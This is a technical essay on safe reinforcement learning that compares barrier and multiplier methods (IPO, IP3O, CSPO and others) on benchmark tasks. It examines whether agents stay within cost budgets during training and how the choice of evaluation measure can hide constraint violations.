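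How quickly a policy approaches its cost limit can change the return it ends with. Suppose a policy has two parameters, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The cost is u, the budget is 1, and the return is u + v²/2 − 0.4·u·v. Training starts at u = 0 and v = 0.2. If u jumps straight to 1, the slope in v is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so v falls to 0 and the return ends at 1. If u rises slowly, v climbs to 1 first and the return ends at 1.1.

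A small change to the return reverses the outcome. Let the return be u + v²/2 − (0.4 − 0.3·u)·v, with the same start. If the agent moves slowly, v falls to 0 while u is still small, and the final return is 1. If the agent goes straight to the limit, the slope in v is positive there, and the final return is 1.4. A slow approach helps only if the reward gradients far from the limit point towards the better region, and the general argument does not ensure that they do.

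Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also report that policy-optimisation methods are often unstable near the limit and train less well as a result. This is a reason to avoid oscillating around the limit, but it does not show that an agent should reach it late.

The earlier C-TRPO benchmark allows a rough check of whether early feasibility by itself raises final reward, because it used the same eight tasks and recorded cost regret, the total overrun across all iterates. P3O had the lowest regret overall, and the lowest of ten methods on six of the eight tasks, but its rewards were low. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to the wide margin it kept below the limit at the end. On RacecarCircle, P3O had a regret of 1,368 and a reward of 0.9, compared with 1,466 and 30.3 for C-TRPO. On HalfCheetah, PPO with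 a learned multiplier had about 32 times C-TRPO's regret and still earned 7% more reward, with both methods under the limit at the end.

C3PO's results are mixed. Its high reward on PointGoal came with a cost 50% over the limit, so the extra cost may explain the reward. On HalfCheetah it stayed well under the limit and earned the least of all eight algorithms. The best evidence for the claim is PointPush, where C3PO earned 4.5 within the limit. Unconstrained PPO earned only 0.9 there, so the training path must have mattered. But C3PO's result varied by 2.6 around its average, and five seeds are few for a task on which most methods barely learn.

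Milosevic and colleagues caption their additional training curves "Hand-picked examples". The benchmark also used a single value of w and ran P3O with its own recommended settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a receding limit. Runs that change only w, with κ and its schedule fixed, would isolate it.

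## Do barrier-trained agents stay within budget during training?

The argument for log barriers is that the penalty becomes infinite at the limit, so an agent that keeps improving its objective can never reach the limit. *CSPO* states that IPO's barrier term prevents iterates from crossing the boundary, but in the paper's own benchmark, IPO finished training over the limit on eight of nine tasks. The argument is valid, so at least one of its premises must have failed in those runs.

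### The argument and its premises

For one constraint, the argument has four steps:

1. The first policy is strictly feasible, so the barrier objective starts at a finite value B₀.
2. No update lowers the objective.
3. The return cannot exceed some maximum J_max, so the barrier term η · log b never falls below B₀ − J_max.
4. The margin b therefore never falls below exp((B₀ − J_max)/η), which is positive, and every iterate is within budget.

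Step 1 assumes a safe start. Step 2 assumes exact cost estimates and small enough steps, because an estimation error or a large step can take the agent past the limit, where the objective is undefined. Step 3 assumes an untruncated logarithm, because truncation makes the penalty finite and a large enough gain in return can then outweigh it. The conclusion covers only expected cost, so it helps only if that is what people want to limit.

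Experiments in deep reinforcement learning usually don't meet the first four premises. Training starts from a random network. In *CSPO*'s benchmark, the agent collects 20,000 steps between updates, or only 20 episodes on tasks with 1,000-step episodes, and then takes about 390 gradient steps on this data. The benchmark also uses OmniSafe's version of IPO, which caps the weight on cost.

The log-barrier method that Ni and Kamgarpour analyse stays much closer to the premises, with a known safe start, an uncapped logarithm, adaptive steps and many trajectories per update. Its estimates are still noisy, so its guarantee holds only with high probability, and that probability has to cover the whole run. If each of 500 updates independently had a 99% chance of leaving the agent within budget, the chance of a run without any violation would be below 1%. A 95% chance over the whole run would require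 a chance of about 99.99% for each update.

### Unsafe episodes behind a safe average

With a budget of 25, a policy that costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 240 in the other 10% has an expected cost of 24, so it is strictly feasible with a margin of 1. A policy that costs exactly 24 in every episode has the same margin, so a log barrier gives both policies the same implicit multiplier. If an agent ran the first policy for 500 updates of 20 episodes each, every iterate would meet the budget and the run would count as safe exploration, even though about 1,000 episodes would have cost nearly ten times the budget.

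Skewed costs also make the margin hard to estimate. With 20 episodes per batch, the agent would see the following.

| Costly episodes in the batch | Average cost | Estimated margin | Share of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 27% |
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 29% |
| 3 or more | 36 or more | −11 or less | 32% |

In about four batches out of ten, the estimated margin is at least 13 times the true one, so the weight on cost is at most a thirteenth of what it should be. In almost a third of batches, a policy that meets its budget appears to be well over it. The policy that always costs 24 would have neither problem, because a single episode is enough to measure its margin exactly.

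On the simulated car task in *Saute RL*, two methods lowered the average cost during training but raised the cost of the worst episodes. The plain algorithm averaged 19.88, with a 99th percentile of 68. CPO averaged 16.75, with a 99th percentile of 73, and a multiplier with PID control averaged 13.72, with a 99th percentile of 83.

A developer can instead use the same barrier to limit the probability of a bad episode, by setting the cost to 1 when an episode's total exceeds 25 and 0 otherwise. The skewed policy has a bad episode with probability 0.10, so it would exceed a budget of 0.05. The agent would need far more data, though, because one bad episode in a batch of 20 already brings the estimate to 0.05.

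### IPO in other groups' benchmarks

*CSPO*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes a multiplier method with an extra correction that applies only when the policy is over budget. The benchmark has nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, 10 million training steps and five random seeds. The paper reports reward and cost averaged over the last 100 of 500 epochs, where an epoch is one round of data collection and updating. EPO uses an exterior penalty that a separate network adjusts.

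| Task | IPO | C-TRPO | EPO | PPO with learned multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3124 / 26.6 | 3043 / 18.0 | 2755 / 13.9 | 3134 / 24.3 | 3232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6270 / 30.4 | 5451 / 15.9 | 5746 / 13.1 | 6415 / 25.5 | 6497 / 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1826 / 23.8 | 2749 / 15.3 | 2102 / 10.9 | 1841 / 24.6 | 2008 / 15.5 |
| Hopper | 186 / 27.1 | 1597 / 23.2 | 1340 / 12.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1692 / 7.1 |
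| Swimmer | 45 / 25.6 | 68 / 16.5 | 42 / 19.2 | 64 / 30.5 | 91 / 4.8 |
| CarButton | 1.1 / 34.7 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 0.1 / 24.2 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 / 27.1 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.9 / 28.6 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 6.4 / 24.3 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 23.4 / 27.5 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 20.2 / 24.6 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

On six of the eight tasks where IPO finished over the limit of 25, the whole 95% confidence interval for its cost was above the limit. Its overruns were mostly small, but it gained little from them, earning less reward than the learned multiplier on seven of the nine tasks. EPO had a lower cost than IPO on every task. Barrier theory predicts the opposite, because a barrier should settle inside the limit and an exact exterior penalty should settle on it.

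These results are stronger evidence against IPO as people run it than against the logarithmic barrier, because OmniSafe's version has no logarithm. The benchmark also used a penalty factor of 10 for IPO on all nine tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues searched for a suitable t on each task. CSPO used one correction strength for the locomotion tasks and another for the navigation tasks.

Hazra and colleagues also ran IPO with code adapted from OmniSafe and a limit of 25. They report that it earned low returns on tasks that limit a robot's speed, which they attribute to the sharp change in gradient near the limit. On navigation tasks, IPO earned high returns but did not find a policy within budget. They wrongly describe IPO as penalising the agent only after a violation. The log barrier applies whenever the policy is under the limit.

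IP3O, the method proposed by Hazra and colleagues, uses a smoothed barrier. Let x be the predicted overrun. The penalty is η·x when the policy is over the limit and η·α·(exp(x/α) − 1) when it is under, where a larger α extends the penalty further below the limit. At a margin b, the weight on cost is therefore η·exp(−b/α), which is finite at the limit and falls quickly below it. In the risky-action example with η = 2 and α = 0.1, the agent settles at p = 0.18. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the original one if η is at least the optimal multiplier. The optimal multiplier in this example is 1, so η = 2 meets that condition, but the original problem's solution is p = 0.25, so the theorem fails.

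The shift provides a safety margin of roughly α · log(η/λ*), where λ* is the optimal multiplier. With a budget of 25 and η at 20 times λ*, the margin is 1.5 units of cost at α = 0.5 and 0.3 at α = 0.1. The smaller margin may explain why lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two locomotion tasks raised the reward but caused frequent violations. Hazra and colleagues used α = 0.5 for the speed-limited tasks, 0.1 for the navigation tasks and 1 for a third set of tasks, and acknowledge frequent violations on the navigation tasks.

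Other evidence on IPO is limited, and all the groups that ran it were proposing a rival method. In Dey and colleagues' P2BPO experiments, IPO also finished over the limit on most tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, a learned multiplier and FOCOPS (a first-order method that works directly on action probabilities). They did not run IPO, so their experiments do not show whether P3O stays within budget better than a log barrier.

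### Violations during training

Final cost does not show how often an agent went over its budget on the way. *CSPO* therefore adds three measures:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the average cost exceeded the limit, counted only after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
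- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

The researchers report full recovery figures for CSPO and five other methods, all of which use multipliers, but not for IPO. The table gives the time to safety and the number of violations for four of the six. APPO adds a squared penalty to the multiplier method.

| Task | CSPO | PPO with learned multiplier | APPO | PPO with PID multiplier |
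|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 / 66 | 7.1 / 112 | 4.1 / 116 | 6.5 / 144 |
| CarButton | 4.5 / 116 | 11.8 / 214 | 5.0 / 142 | 12.3 / 108 |
| Ant | 5.2 / 123 | 14.0 / 122 | 4.6 / 139 | 8.9 / 135 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 / 101 | 9.7 / 140 | 4.2 / 135 | 6.5 / 124 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 / 40 | 26.3 / 110 | 3.2 / 84 | 9.3 / 118 |

The second number probably counts epochs rather than separate violations, because 112 violations of seven epochs each would not fit into 500 epochs. If it covers the 350 epochs after the first 30% of training, the CSPO agent exceeded its limit on Ant in about a third of those epochs, although its final cost of 24.5 met the budget. The learned multiplier had almost the same final cost and number of violations on that task but took nearly three times as long to recover. CSPO recovered fastest on most tasks, though APPO was faster on all three locomotion tasks in the table.

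On eight tasks, IPO's average cost over the last 100 epochs was above the limit of 25, so its agents were still exceeding the limit in at least some of those epochs. How long these violations lasted and how common they were earlier in training remain unknown.

Part of the recovery time is measurement noise. If a policy's true cost stayed exactly at the limit, each epoch's average would still be over the limit about half of the time, and an apparent violation would last two epochs on average. CSPO's time to safety of 3.1 epochs on PointGoal is not far above that. Time to safety is also undefined for a violation that never ends, so a method can look better if its worst runs never recover.

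Excluding the first 30% of training removes 150 epochs, or 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. This is reasonable for comparing how well trained agents recover, but it omits the period that matters for safe exploration, when a randomly initialised agent is most likely to exceed its limit.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Most papers plot cost as the average of several runs, which can hide oscillation. Suppose the cost in each of five runs oscillates between 10 and 38, with the runs evenly spaced through the cycle. Their average is a flat line at 24. With a limit of 25, every run is over the limit for nearly half of its training, but the published curve never crosses it. Smoothing a single run's curve over a full cycle has the same effect.

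*CSPO* reports final costs as interquartile means, which leave out the extreme runs. If five runs ended at costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 60, the ordinary mean would be 30.4. Dropping the highest and lowest runs gives 24, which is within the limit. An interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance across few seeds, but the run that ended at 60 may matter most for safety.

Papers also differ in how large an overrun they accept. Zhang and colleagues report a final cost of 0.51 ± 0.10 for P3O on a task with a limit of 0.5, and describe it as satisfying the constraint. By that standard, IPO's cost of 25.6 ± 1.4 on Swimmer would also satisfy its constraint.

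*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) adds up every violation since training began and uses the total as its main criterion for safety-critical tasks. Its algorithm, DRPO, had the lowest total on every task. The researchers attribute part of this to sample efficiency, because a method that learns a model of its environment needs fewer real interactions and so has fewer chances to violate the constraint.

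A total like this suits tasks where any cost is unacceptable, but it can mislead when the budget is above zero. Suppose agent A has an expected cost of 24 per episode in all 500 epochs of 20 episodes. Agent B has an expected cost of 0 in 450 epochs and 100 in the other 50. Agent A's total cost is 240,000 and agent B's is 100,000, so B looks safer. But with a budget of 25 per episode, A never exceeds it and B exceeds it by 75 in 50 epochs. Cost regret, which adds up only the overruns, here once per epoch, is 0 for A and 3,750 for B.

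| Measure | Used in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean of cost over the last 100 epochs | *CSPO* | The first 80% of training and the worst runs |
| Share of epochs over the limit after the first 30% | *CSPO* | Early violations and the size of each overrun |
| Average curve across seeds | Zhang and colleagues | Oscillations that cancel between runs |
| Test episodes after training | Dey and colleagues | All violations during training |
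| Cost regret | The C-TRPO benchmark | Whether the total came from one large overrun or many small ones |
| Total violations since training began | *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* | Whether any policy exceeded a budget above zero |
| Percentiles of episode cost | *Saute RL* | When the costly episodes happened |

Ni and Kamgarpour sort earlier theoretical results by whether they bound the average violation across all iterates, the violation of the last iterate, or the violation of every iterate. With a budget of 25, a sequence of policies whose costs alternate between 0 and 50 would satisfy a guarantee of zero average violation, even though every second policy has a cost of twice the budget.

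### Replies in defence of barriers

Many applications need only the final policy to be safe. Milosevic and colleagues give training in simulation and alignment fine-tuning as examples. IPO did not meet this standard in the benchmarks above, where its final policies also exceeded the limit. The walking robots trained with a modified IPO are better evidence for the method, since they met their limits after training when the settings were suitable.

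A developer who needs only one safe policy can also choose among the many that training produces, but this works only if they test the candidates on new episodes. Suppose 100 saved policies all have a true average cost of 26 against a limit of 25, and episode costs have a standard deviation of 15. With 20 episodes each, about 38 would appear to be within budget. Choosing by training data would therefore often select a policy whose cost looks lower than it is.

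Another remedy is to train with a tighter limit than the real one. In *CSPO*'s benchmark, IPO exceeded the limit of 25 on eight tasks, by 0.6 to 9.7. If these overruns stayed the same under a limit of 20, six of the eight tasks would end below 25, but Humanoid and CarButton would not. Finding the right reduction for a new task takes trial runs, as does choosing IPO's t.

Methods proven to keep the agent safe throughout training need more samples. Ni and Kamgarpour's log-barrier method needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples to get within ε of the best permitted return, up to an error from the policy class. A multiplier method that guarantees only zero average violation needs on the order of ε⁻⁴. Ignoring constants, the log-barrier method needs 100 times as much data at ε = 0.1. Training in a simulator does not require the stronger guarantee, so the extra data has no benefit there.

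The experiments on simulated robots do not show how such a method would compare with IPO. Ni and Kamgarpour note that Usmanova and colleagues had applied the same log-barrier algorithm successfully to benchmark control problems. Neither *CSPO* nor Hazra and colleagues used that algorithm as a baseline, so their results come from a barrier with a capped weight and no control of the step size near the limit.
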